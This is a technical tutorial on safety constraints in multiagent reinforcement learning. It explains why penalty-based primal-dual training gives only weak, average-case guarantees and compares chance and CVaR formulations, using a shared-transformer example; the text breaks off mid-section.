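# Probabilistic safety constraints in multiagent reinforcement learning, and why penalty-based training gives only weak safety

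## How groups of learning agents are trained under constraints

Multiagent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Often they must also keep that environment within limits. For example, the power flowing through a transformer must not exceed its capacity, and the drones in a swarm must not collide. The common way to teach such limits is to subtract a penalty from every agent's reward and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the agents break the limit and lowering it when they are well within it.

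### States, actions and rewards

A simple example is a building run by one control program, called the agent. Time runs in steps, and at each step the building is in some state, made up of the hour, indoor temperature, battery charge and electrical load. The agent picks an action, such as turning down the heating or discharging the battery. The building then moves to a new state, partly by chance, because nobody controls the weather or the occupants. The agent then receives a reward, a single number. A sensible reward here is minus the cost of electricity, minus some amount for discomfort.

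The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish. For example, *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a day of electric-vehicle charging as an episode of 288 five-minute steps.

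Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the episode, with earlier steps counting for more. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much more: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from the start gets multiplied by $\gamma^t$. It helps to scale the sum so that the weights add up to one over an endless run, which turns it into a weighted average:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

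With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 0.01, and the step 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.0037. If steps last five minutes, an event eight hours into the day counts for little more than a third as much as the same event at the start. The penalty for breaking a limit is part of the reward, so the same weights apply to it.

### Two buildings on one transformer

Now let a second building, with its own agent, draw power through the same transformer, whose rating is 100 kW. Write $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the two loads. The constraint function C is a number that anyone who knows the state $x$ can compute:

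$$C(x) = \ell_A + \ell_B - 100 .$$

The state is safe when C is zero or less. A combined load of 120 kW gives C = 20, which is an overload, while 85 kW gives C = −15, which leaves 15 kW of spare capacity.

The example simplifies a problem that motivated *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022). In that problem, several buildings connect to the power network at a common point, where the voltage must stay within bounds. *PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulates one version with three buildings, each with heating and cooling, solar panels and a battery. Solar output drops suddenly while demand is high. If each building is controlled only for its own comfort and consumption, the common voltage can fall below its limit even though each building meets its own constraints, because the voltage depends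 on their combined behavior.

Shared transformers are another practical case. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) study a 42 kW transformer that supplies both vehicle chargers and households, though they use one charging policy for all the chargers instead of separate agents. They also note that loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how hot the transformer already is. The frequency and size of overloads therefore both matter, and a single brief one is not necessarily disastrous.

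With several agents, each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own observations. Building A's program observes A's temperature and battery charge but not B's. The agents' policies together form the joint policy, which determines how the load on the transformer behaves. Tabas and colleagues also give each agent its own reward, $r^i$, so neither building's reward depends on the other's bill. Other researchers give the whole team one reward, as *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) does for robots that carry a load together. Researchers treat the constraint in much the same way in both settings.

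### Shared information in training, none when acting

Most work of this kind uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a simulator or a coordinator gives every agent the full state, the value of C and the current penalty weight. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this as the most common of three arrangements. In the other two, agents share information either throughout training and execution or never.

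The shared information typically goes into a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the critic can use any information available during training because it isn't used once the agents are acting, but the policies can't rely on information available only during training.

Tabas and colleagues assume, for practical reasons, that agents do not communicate during operation. Building owners want privacy, and the communication equipment is mostly missing; even smart meters typically exchange data with the utility only a few times a day. When the two buildings run on their own, nobody computes C or adjusts the penalty, and building A cannot tell whether B is drawing 30 kW or 50 kW. A can therefore leave room for B only if its policy learned to do so during training.

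Training the agents separately, with no coordination, is risky. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) point out in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents which each handle the constraint independently may still break it collectively. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), the same researchers tried a compromise with a district of buildings under a common cap on grid use. The buildings train separately, but in operation each keeps adjusting its own copy of the penalty weight and averages it with its neighbours' copies. Without the averaging, the buildings stayed under the cap only by putting off their demand indefinitely.

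### The constrained problem and its two updates

What the transformer's owner would like is C ≤ 0 at every step. Tabas and colleagues consider that too difficult to achieve at all times in a system with randomness, and in some cases too conservative. The standard formulation puts a bound on an average in its place, which is a much looser demand. Each agent solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t r^i_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t C(x_t)\Big]\le 0 ,$$

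where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, that is, the average over many episodes. The left-hand side of the second part is the discounted average of C, and this type of limit is an expected constraint.

Learning algorithms are built to maximise a reward and have no natural place for a side condition. The multiplier, λ, supplies one. It is a weight of zero or more, and each agent trains on the augmented reward

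$$\tilde r^i_t = r^i_t - \lambda\, C(x_t) .$$

The subtracted signal is the penalty, and in the standard version it is C itself. At λ = 2, an overload of 20 kW reduces each agent's reward at that step by 40. C is negative when there is slack, so 15 kW of slack raises each agent's reward by 30.

Nobody knows in advance what λ should be, so training looks for it along with the policies. Formally, the policies maximise the expected augmented reward while λ minimises it, and the algorithm alternates between two updates. Writing $\theta_i$ for the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $\bar C$ for the discounted average of C measured in recent episodes, they are

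$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta_\theta \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r^i_t-\lambda C(x_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda \bar C\} .$$

The first update moves each policy a small step in the direction that raises its augmented reward at the current λ. The second update raises λ if the constraint was broken on average and lowers it if there was slack, but never below zero. The step sizes $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ control how far each update moves the policies and λ. In optimisation theory, the expression used in both updates is called a Lagrangian, the policies are the primal variables and λ is the dual variable, so this is called a primal-dual method.

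Many papers use a nonnegative cost and require its average to stay below a budget $d$. Subtracting $d$ from the cost gives a C of the kind used here. Tabas and colleagues update λ after every episode and cap it. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues update it once per batch of episodes, with a controller that responds to both the current violation and the accumulated total.

The designer can also fix λ at a large value, as Biagioni and colleagues did, and in their simulation the voltage violations disappeared by the end of training. In general, how well this works depends on whether the designer finds a good value, by luck or by search. In their district experiment, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues required that grid use average at most 27% of peak demand and that the buildings eventually meet all their demand, with one weight for each requirement. They trained agents at 414 fixed pairs of weights,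 and only 7 pairs met both requirements. The main advantage of adjusting λ during training is that it spares the designer this search, but it does not always give better results. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues found that adjusted multipliers did no better than hand-set ones on a large charging district, and on their single transformer a short search found a fixed pair that served drivers better.

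### Three rounds of multiplier updates

Suppose that building A is most comfortable at 70 kW and building B at 50 kW, and that each further kilowatt of reduction lowers comfort more than the last. Let A's reward be $-(70-\ell_A)^2/12$ and B's be $-(50-\ell_B)^2/8$. After subtracting the penalty, A's reward is highest at a load of 70 − 6λ and B's at 50 − 4λ. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the loads stay constant within each episode, so the discounted average of C equals C, and that both buildings reach their best loads before λ changes. The step size $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.15 and λ starts at zero.

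| Round | λ | Load of A (kW) | Load of B (kW) | Combined (kW) | C | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 20 | 0 + 0.15 × 20 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 52 | 38 | 90 | −10 | 3 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 61 | 44 | 105 | 5 | 1.5 + 0.15 × 5 = 2.25 |

In the first round the limit costs nothing and both buildings ignore it. The overload of 20 kW pushes λ up to 3, which turns out to be too much: in the second round the buildings cut back so far that they leave 10 kW unused. λ falls, the load creeps over the rating again, and λ rises a little. Each swing is half the size of the one before, and λ closes in on 2, where A draws 58 kW, B draws 42 kW and the transformer carries exactly 100 kW. (At a step size of 0.2, λ would jump between 0 and 4 for ever.)

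At the final value, λ = 2, one more kilowatt would be worth 2 units of reward to either building. This is why Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the multiplier as the "price" of violating the constraint. In response to the same multiplier, A cuts 12 kW and B cuts 8 kW.

In real training, the algorithm estimates the average of C from a limited number of noisy episodes, the policies are still improving when λ changes, and the load varies within the day.

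### Origins and present use

The idea is older than its use with several agents. The arrangement of states, actions and rewards described above is formally called a Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) added limits to it. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book deals with a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Its table of contents already lists a Lagrangian approach. Kushwaha and colleagues trace what they call the prevalent framework for safe reinforcement learning back to Altman.

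In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe pairing a gradient step on the policy with a corrective step on the multiplier as "widely adopted" for a single agent. They extend this method to agents that each have their own constraint and multiplier and exchange information only with their neighbours.

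In late 2026, this recipe was still the usual starting point for agents that share a constraint. Zheng and colleagues call the two alternating updates "canonical" and change only how the first one divides the penalty among agents. An agent whose actions had more influence on a violation takes a larger share, while λ still depends on the undivided total. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests attacks on algorithms including MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds non-negative multipliers to MAPPO, a popular multiagent algorithm.

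Huang and colleagues used a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian for four charging stations on a simulated power network. Over 100 test episodes, the average voltage violation was 0.42% of the nominal voltage, compared with 0.61% for plain MAPPO. Their version also encoded past observations better, which may account for part of the gain. The violation did not fall to zero, and the two updates do not guarantee that it will.

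In the transformer example, training settles when λ stops changing. If λ is above zero, that happens when the discounted average of C is zero. The load could then stay at 100 kW all day or spend part of the day well above it, so the transformer's owner can't count on the load staying at or below 100 kW.

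## What the standard penalty guarantees and what it leaves open

Once λ has settled, the method by itself guarantees only that the discounted average of C is zero or less. The modified penalties that bound the probability or severity of violations rely on the same short derivation, with another signal in place of C.

### What follows when the multiplier settles

Write $D$ for the expected discounted average of C under the current joint policy, and $R_i$ for the same average of agent $i$'s own reward. The expected augmented reward then splits in two:

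$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r^i_t-\lambda C(x_t)\big)\Big] = R_i-\lambda D .$$

λ moves in the direction that lowers this expression. Tabas and colleagues look at where λ can come to rest. If $D$ is positive, a larger λ makes the expression smaller, so λ is still rising. If $D$ is negative, a smaller λ makes it smaller, so λ is still falling, unless it is already zero. That leaves two resting places: $D = 0$, or $D < 0$ with λ at zero. In both, $D \le 0$.

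The update rule gives the same result directly, as Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove for a team of agents with one shared multiplier. At a fixed point $\lambda^*$ the update changes nothing, so

$$\lambda^*=\max\{0,\ \lambda^*+\eta_\lambda D\}.$$

This forces $D = 0$ if $\lambda^*$ is above zero, and $D \le 0$ if $\lambda^*$ is zero. The proof uses only the multiplier update, so it works for any number of agents and doesn't require their policies to perform well. For example, two buildings that draw no power also satisfy the condition.

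The argument holds only if λ is free to move. With a cap like the one Tabas and colleagues use, λ may settle at the cap while $D$ is still positive. In the transformer example, a cap of 1.5 would leave the combined load permanently at 105 kW. Anyone relying on the fixed-point guarantee should therefore check that the final λ is below the cap.

λ may also never settle. Shmueli and Shperberg have a weaker result for that case. Each update raises λ by at least $\eta_\lambda$ times the measured average $\bar C_k$, because the floor at zero can only push λ up. Adding up $K$ updates gives

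$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bar C_k\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda K}.$$

In the three rounds worked through earlier, C was 20, −10 and 5, which averages 5, and the right-hand side is 2.25 / (0.15 × 3), also 5. If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the average over all of training meets the limit. This does not guarantee that the final policies meet it. With the step size of 0.2, for example, the load would swing between 120 kW and 80 kW forever. C would average zero over training, but a designer who stopped at a 120 kW round would install policies that overload the transformer by 20 kW all day. Shmueli and Shperberg note that their results neither prove convergence nor bound the number of episodes with violations.

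### The occupation measure

$D$ is an average over time and over episodes at once. To see which states it covers, and with what weight, let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density of state $x$ at step $t$ under the joint policy. The expected value of C at step $t$ is $\int C(x)\,p_t(x)\,dx$. Tabas and colleagues assume that C is bounded, so the sum over steps and the integral over states can change places:

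$$D=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\int C(x)\,p_t(x)\,dx=\int C(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx,\qquad \mu(x)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t p_t(x).$$

The function μ is the occupation measure. The weights add up to one, so μ is a probability distribution, and $D$ is the mean of C for a state drawn from μ.

Drawing such a state is easy. Run the system, and at every step stop with probability 1 − γ and write down the current state; otherwise go on. With γ = 0.99 there is a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use the same device to read a discounted sum as a plain sum over an episode that ends at a random moment. The run is still going at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, which is exactly the discount. (Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which belongs to the probability of stopping exactly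 at step $t$.)

As γ goes to 0, the occupation measure becomes the distribution of starting states. Constraining that distribution would be useless here, because C depends on the state and no agent has acted yet when the episode starts. As γ goes to 1, the measure approaches the long-run distribution of states, if the system has one. For values of γ in between, it is a blend. Tabas and colleagues illustrate this with a state whose mean starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% a step towards 0. At γ = 0.95, the mean under the occupation measure is about 0.51, roughly halfway between the starting mean and the long-run mean.

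The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the usual summary of how far ahead the measure reaches. It is the expected length of the randomly stopped run. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or eight hours and twenty minutes if a step lasts five minutes. Steps beyond the horizon still carry weight. The first $K$ steps carry a share $1-\gamma^K$ of the total, so the first 100 carry about 63%, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95%. Tabas and colleagues therefore also define the horizon by the share of weight one is willing to ignore, and show that 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to ignoring about $1/e$, or 37%.

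Real episodes are finite, so for an episode whose last step is $T$, the weights add up to $1-\gamma^{T+1}$ instead of one. Dividing by that number makes them a proper distribution again. This does not change the sign of the average, so $D \le 0$ means the same thing as before.

### Slack that offsets overloads

Suppose the transformer runs 10 kW under its rating for 80% of the weighted time and 30 kW over for the other 20%. The average of C is

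$$0.8\times(-10)+0.2\times 30=-2 ,$$

so the joint policy meets the constraint with 2 kW to spare, while the transformer carries 130 kW for a fifth of the weighted time.

The penalty rewards this pattern. At λ = 2, each step with 10 kW of slack adds 20 to each agent's reward, and each step with 30 kW of overload subtracts 60. Ignoring the discount, four steps of slack and one of overload add 80 − 60 = 20, which is more than each agent would get from holding the load at exactly 100 kW. The multiplier update doesn't correct this. With $D$ at −2, the update lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for overloads, and λ keeps falling until $D$ or λ reaches zero. With the same 80/20 split, $D = 0$ allows overloads of 40 kW. Training will use up the spare 2 kW if the buildings have any use for the power, so it is not a safety margin.

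*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that adds up only the amounts by which the mean cost of each decision exceeds a limit. Lower costs at one step therefore cannot offset an excess at another. Applied to the transformer, the same idea gives an average overload of 0.2 × 30 = 6 kW, whereas the standard average shows 2 kW of slack.

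Nonnegative costs don't remove the problem when the budget is positive, because budget unused at one step is available at another. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about isolated unsafe actions and proposes calculating a new limit for each action from the remaining budget and time. That requires tracking the cost during operation, which the two buildings can't do.

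### Good episodes that offset bad ones

The average also runs across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25 on the expected cost of an episode. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, which is within the limit, but the worst 10% of episodes average 100, four times the limit. Trained policies can show the same pattern. In the paper's tests, one algorithm averaged 19 with the same limit, but 139 over its worst 10% of episodes.

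More training with the same penalty won't help, because the multiplier update depends only on $D$. A joint policy that holds the load at exactly 100 kW has $D = 0$, and so does one that runs at 99 kW for 99% of the weighted time and at 199 kW for the remaining 1%. Neither changes λ. If the second policy gives the occupants slightly more comfort, it has the higher augmented reward, and training will favor it.

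Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that the constraint averages over initial states as well as trajectories, so individual runs can break the limit even under the best policy that the constraint allows. The buildings could overload the transformer on every cold day if enough mild days bring the average down. *SteinGate* (2026) raises the concern that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophic failure. Even the share of weighted time above the limit doesn't determine how the overloads are spread over time. A share of 20% could mean a few hours every day or all of every fifth day.

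Expected constraints are still common in new work. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, for example, bound discounted averages. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter in one respect, because it requires every policy the learner tries during training to satisfy the constraint, not just the final one. But that constraint is still a limit on the expected cost of an episode.

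### Late violations

Discounting adds a separate problem because it gives later overloads less weight. With γ = 0.99 and a day of 288 five-minute steps starting at midnight, the hours from 6 to 9 p.m. make up 12.5% of the day but only 3.7% of the discounted weight. Demand is often highest in those hours. If the buildings overload the transformer by 20 kW for all three hours, they can offset it by staying an average of about 0.8 kW below the rating for the rest of the day. Without discounting, they would have to average 2.9 kW below it.

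Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how bad this can get. Let $U_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. No step up to $T$ has a weight below $\gamma^T$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}U_t\Big]\ \le\ \gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tU_t\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, and the sum on the right is the discounted count. At γ = 0.99, the factor $\gamma^{-T}$ is about 18 for the 288-step day and about 23,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps. These are worst cases, in which every violation comes at the end. A less extreme case is an overload during the last 75 minutes of every day, which takes up 5.2% of the time but less than 1% of the discounted weight.

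Setting γ to 1 would remove the problem in episodes of fixed length. Mestres and colleagues still trained their robots with γ below 1 and a smoothed cost because this combination worked better in practice. In tasks without an end, discounting keeps the sum finite, but the safety guarantee that Paternain and colleagues derive then covers only the period up to a time chosen in advance.

The two updates don't have to use the same average, however. Shmueli and Shperberg train the policies on discounted cost but update the multiplier with the total undiscounted cost of an episode. The fixed-point argument applies to whichever average enters the multiplier update, so their guarantee, if λ settles, covers late costs in full. But the two updates no longer optimize a common objective, because a late violation counts in full when λ is updated and is discounted when the policies are trained. A claim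 that a policy "satisfies the constraint" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which average it refers to.

### What a mean does say about large violations

Tabas and colleagues assume in their analysis that C is bounded, so its mean gives some information about its tails. The assumption fits a quantity like the load on a transformer, which cannot take arbitrary values. They also write that, in general, the mean of a distribution gives no information about its tails, and that the discounted average of C gives no practical safety guarantee. The first claim is right for a quantity that can take any value, but not for a bounded one.

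The tool is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has mean $M$, it reaches a level $b$ or more with probability at most $M/b$, since otherwise those cases alone would lift the mean above $M$. Suppose C never falls below $-m$. Then $C+m$ is never negative, and if the mean of C is at most zero, the mean of $C+m$ is at most $m$. For any $a$ above zero this gives

$$\Pr(C\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{m}{m+a},$$

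where the probability refers to a state drawn from the occupation measure. If the load never drops more than 10 kW below the rating, the transformer can be 30 kW or more over it for at most 10/40, or 25%, of the weighted time.

| Most slack possible, $m$ (kW) | Largest share of weighted time at 10 kW over or more | Largest share at 30 kW over or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 75% | 50% |
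| 100 | 91% | 77% |

No better bound follows from the same facts, because a load that is 30 kW over the limit for 25% of the weighted time and 10 kW under for the rest averages exactly the limit. The floor also limits how severe overloads can be. During the worst 10% of weighted time, the load can average at most $9m$ over the limit, because the other 90% can offset no more than that. For $m = 10$, this is an average overload of 90 kW.

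The bound does little to limit how often small violations occur. As $a$ approaches zero, the permitted share approaches 100%. For example, a load that is 1 kW over the limit for 90% of the weighted time and 9 kW under it for the other 10% meets the constraint. The bound also weakens as the maximum slack, $m$, grows, and $m$ depends on the buildings, not on training. If both buildings can switch off completely, $m$ is 100 kW, and if their solar panels can feed power back through the transformer, it is larger still.

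A lower average tightens the bound. If the average is $-s$, the numerator becomes $m-s$. In the 80/20 example, with $m = 10$ and an average of −2, the bound is 8/40 = 20%, which equals the actual probability. A designer could demand an average of −8 kW, which with the same floor would limit overloads of 30 kW or more to at most 5% of the weighted time. But the buildings would then have to run close to their minimum load nearly always. Penalizing the probability of overload directly is usually a better way to limit it.

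If a cost is never negative and its mean is at most $d$, Markov's inequality implies that the cost is $a$ or more with probability at most $d/a$. With Tetteh and Fleming's limit of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. The bound again doesn't limit how many episodes exceed 25.

At $d = 0$ the expected constraint is no longer loose. A non-negative cost with a mean of zero is zero with probability one, so the agent must never enter an unsafe state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for using this version whenever the real requirement is "never", on the grounds that a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that people tune to make learning work. A limit of zero is hard to meet, though. Shmueli and Shperberg compared three methods on simulated battles with a limit of zero lost units, and only one met it, on a single map.

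The standard penalty does give a guarantee, though a weak one, so Tabas and colleagues overstate their case a little. Their practical conclusion still holds, because the guarantee is too loose to act on for a system with a lot of possible slack. A policy trained with the standard penalty need not behave badly, and in one of their simulations it was more cautious than necessary. But the designer can't tell from the guarantee which of these outcomes to expect.

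### When an expected constraint is the right one

Bounding an average makes sense when harm adds up and a saving at one time offsets an excess at another, as with energy bills, operating costs and many kinds of wear. At a flat tariff, a building that uses 10 kWh too much on Monday and 10 kWh too little on Tuesday costs its owner nothing extra. Such budgets rarely call for discounting within the day, since a kilowatt-hour used at step 250 costs as much as one used at step 1, so the multiplier update should use the undiscounted total.

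Harm that evens out within an episode may not even out between episodes, so this needs a separate check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the constraints on networked drones by type: avoiding collisions applies in every state, limits on communication delay may be statistical, and battery reserve may concern a mission as a whole. Within one flight, energy use adds up, so low use in the first half can offset high use in the second. But a drone that lands with a half-full battery doesn't help another that ran out mid-flight. An expected constraint would therefore not suit battery reserve, though it would suit the fleet's electricity bill, which adds up across flights.

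Overloading the transformer can cause both kinds of harm. According to the loading guides, the damage depends on heat, which takes time to build up, but an average of load minus rating treats one hour at 40 kW over the rating the same as four hours at 10 kW over. If engineers can estimate from load and temperature how much service life the transformer loses at each step, constraining the expected value of that estimate is defensible, because lost life adds up. For overloads that trip the protection and cut off both buildings, the owner instead needs a limit on how often they happen.

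## Choosing the safety statement to enforce

A joint policy that overloads the transformer at most 5% of the time can still overload it every day, and so violate a limit of "overloaded on at most 5% of days". The owner therefore has to choose which statement to enforce before anyone designs a penalty. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and note that researchers have focused on new algorithms and paid little attention to how the formulations relate. The seven do not include CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, which matters when large overloads do more harm than small ones.

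### Statements about a moment picked at random

Write $x\sim\mu$ for a state drawn from the occupation measure, in which early moments are more likely. In this notation, the expected constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[C(x)]\le 0 .$$

The load may average no more than the transformer's rating.

The discounted chance constraint limits how often the load is too high:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x)>\alpha\big)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(C(x_t)>\alpha\big)\le\delta .$$

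The load may exceed the rating by more than α kW for at most a share δ of weighted time. If the tolerance α is zero, every overload counts, while a tolerance of 30 excludes overloads of up to 30 kW. Overloads above α all count the same, so with α at 30, an overload of 31 kW counts as much as one of 300 kW.

To limit severity, take the worst share $s$ of weighted time and average C over it. The level at which that worst share begins is the value at risk, $v_s$: the lowest level that C exceeds for at most a share $s$ of weighted time. The CVaR of states is the average beyond it, and the constraint keeps this average at or below some level $b$:

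$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s=\frac1s\int_{C(x)\ge v_s}C(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx\le b .$$

(The formula assumes that no single value of C has a positive probability.) Suppose again that the load is 30 kW over the rating for 20% of weighted time and 10 kW under it for the rest. The load then averages 30 kW over the rating in the worst 10% of weighted time and 10 kW over in the worst 40%. A CVaR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share it averages over. Tabas and colleagues label the worst 10% as 0.9, while other authors write 0.1.

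### Statements about a whole episode

The whole-episode chance constraint covers every step from 0 to the last step, $T$:

$$\Pr\big(C(x_t)>0\text{ for at least one }t\le T\big)\le\delta .$$

With δ = 5% and one-day episodes, the load must stay within the rating all day on at least 95% of days. Control engineers call this requirement a joint chance constraint. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets it (1 − δ)-safe.

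Another option is to add up the harm in each episode and limit how often the total is too large. Let $c(x)$ be a cost that is zero in every safe state and positive in every unsafe one, such as the number of kilowatts above the rating, and let $Z=\sum_t\gamma^t c(x_t)$ be the episode's total. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require

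$$\Pr(Z\le d)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Without discounting, and with the time step taken into account, $Z$ is the day's overload in kilowatt-hours. With $d$ = 20 kWh and δ = 5%, the buildings may overload the transformer by 20 kW for an hour every day, and may far exceed 20 kWh on one day in twenty. With $d$ = 0, this statement becomes the whole-episode chance constraint.

A constraint on the CVaR of episode costs limits the average of $Z$ over the worst share of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's example of good episodes offsetting bad ones concerns this measure. It can differ between cases where the CVaR of states is the same. Suppose overloads of 30 kW fill either a fifth of every day's weighted time or the whole of every fifth day. In both cases, the overload averages 30 kW over the worst 10% of weighted time. But over the worst 10% of days, it averages 6 kW in the first case and 30 kW in the second.

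### Safety with certainty

The strictest statement allows no violations at all:

$$\Pr\big(C(x_t)\le0\text{ for every }t\big)=1 .$$

Wachi and colleagues also list a version for episode totals, $\Pr(Z\le d)=1$, in which no episode exceeds its budget $d$. They observe that requiring certainty usually lowers the reward.

Certainty is sometimes easy to get without learning. If building A caps its load at 58 kW and building B caps its load at 42 kW, the transformer never carries more than 100 kW, and the buildings don't need to communicate. But A can't use B's share when B's occupants are away. If a building can't fully control its load, for example because its solar panels may suddenly stop producing, there may be no policy that gives certainty.

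### What follows from what

The table uses 5% throughout for the permitted probability and for the worst share.

| Statement | What it still permits | What it guarantees besides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected constraint | Any overload that slack offsets at another time or in another episode | Only the loose bounds from Markov's inequality |
| Discounted chance constraint | A short overload of any size in every episode | Nothing about whole episodes, unless the allowance is very small |
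| CVaR of states at most $b$ | Short overloads in every episode | An average C of at most $b$; C above $b$ for at most 5% of weighted time |
| Whole-episode chance constraint | Overloads of any size and length in 5% of episodes | The discounted chance constraint; the chance constraint on total cost for any budget |
| Chance constraint on total cost, budget $d$ | Overloads up to the budget in every episode, and without limit in 5% of them | The whole-episode constraint if $d$ = 0 |
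| CVaR of episode costs at most $d$ | Overloads in every episode | An expected total of at most $d$; the chance constraint on total cost with budget $d$ |
| Certainty at every step | No overloads | All of the above, if $b$ and $d$ are zero or more |

The guarantees for CVaR follow from its definition. The average over the worst 5% of outcomes is at least as high as both the level at which the worst 5% begins and the average over all outcomes.

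The whole-episode constraint implies the discounted one because a step can be unsafe only in an episode that contains a violation. If at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, each step is unsafe with probability at most 5%, so any weighted average of these probabilities is also at most 5%.

However, the whole-episode constraint does not imply the expected constraint on C. If the load is exactly 100 kW on 95% of days and 200 kW on the other 5%, it averages 5 kW over the rating. Chen and colleagues describe the cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one. That is correct in the case they analyze, where the cumulative quantity is the share of safe steps, but not when that quantity is C.

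When a system has several limits, the designer must also choose whether to bound the probability of violating each limit or of violating any of them. If each of ten transformers is overloaded for at most 5% of weighted time, there could still be an overload somewhere for as much as 50% of it. Tabas and colleagues propose a joint condition to control the probability of violating any limit, but as they write it, the condition counts a violation only when every limit is exceeded at once. Nine of the ten transformers could then be permanently overloaded without registering a violation. To bound the probability of any violation, the designer should count a state as unsafe when it breaks at least one limit.

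### Five percent of the time or five percent of episodes

If every episode has 21 steps and exactly one of them is unsafe, then 20 of every 21 steps (95.2%) are safe. This meets "unsafe at most 5% of the time", even though no episode is safe throughout.

Limiting the risk separately at each step can still allow a violation in every episode. If one of an episode's 21 steps is unsafe, and its position is random, each step is unsafe with a probability of only 1/21, or 4.8%. Paternain and colleagues point out that an earlier definition of safety limited the risk separately for each state, and they adopt the stricter definition, which covers the whole episode.

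Discounting makes the gap larger. At γ = 0.99, step 50 has a weight of $0.01\times0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6% of the total, so one violation at step 50 of every episode uses only about 12% of a 5% allowance. Eight unsafe steps in a row, starting at step 50, add up to 4.7%, which is still under the allowance.

The same allowance permits many more violations late in the episode. In the 288-step day, the buildings could overload the transformer from about seven in the evening until midnight every day of the year and still meet a discounted chance constraint of 5%.

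### Converting a limit on steps into a limit on episodes

A step-level limit can still secure whole episodes if it is tight enough. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the state at step $t$ is unsafe. An episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le\sum_{t=0}^{T}p_t .$$

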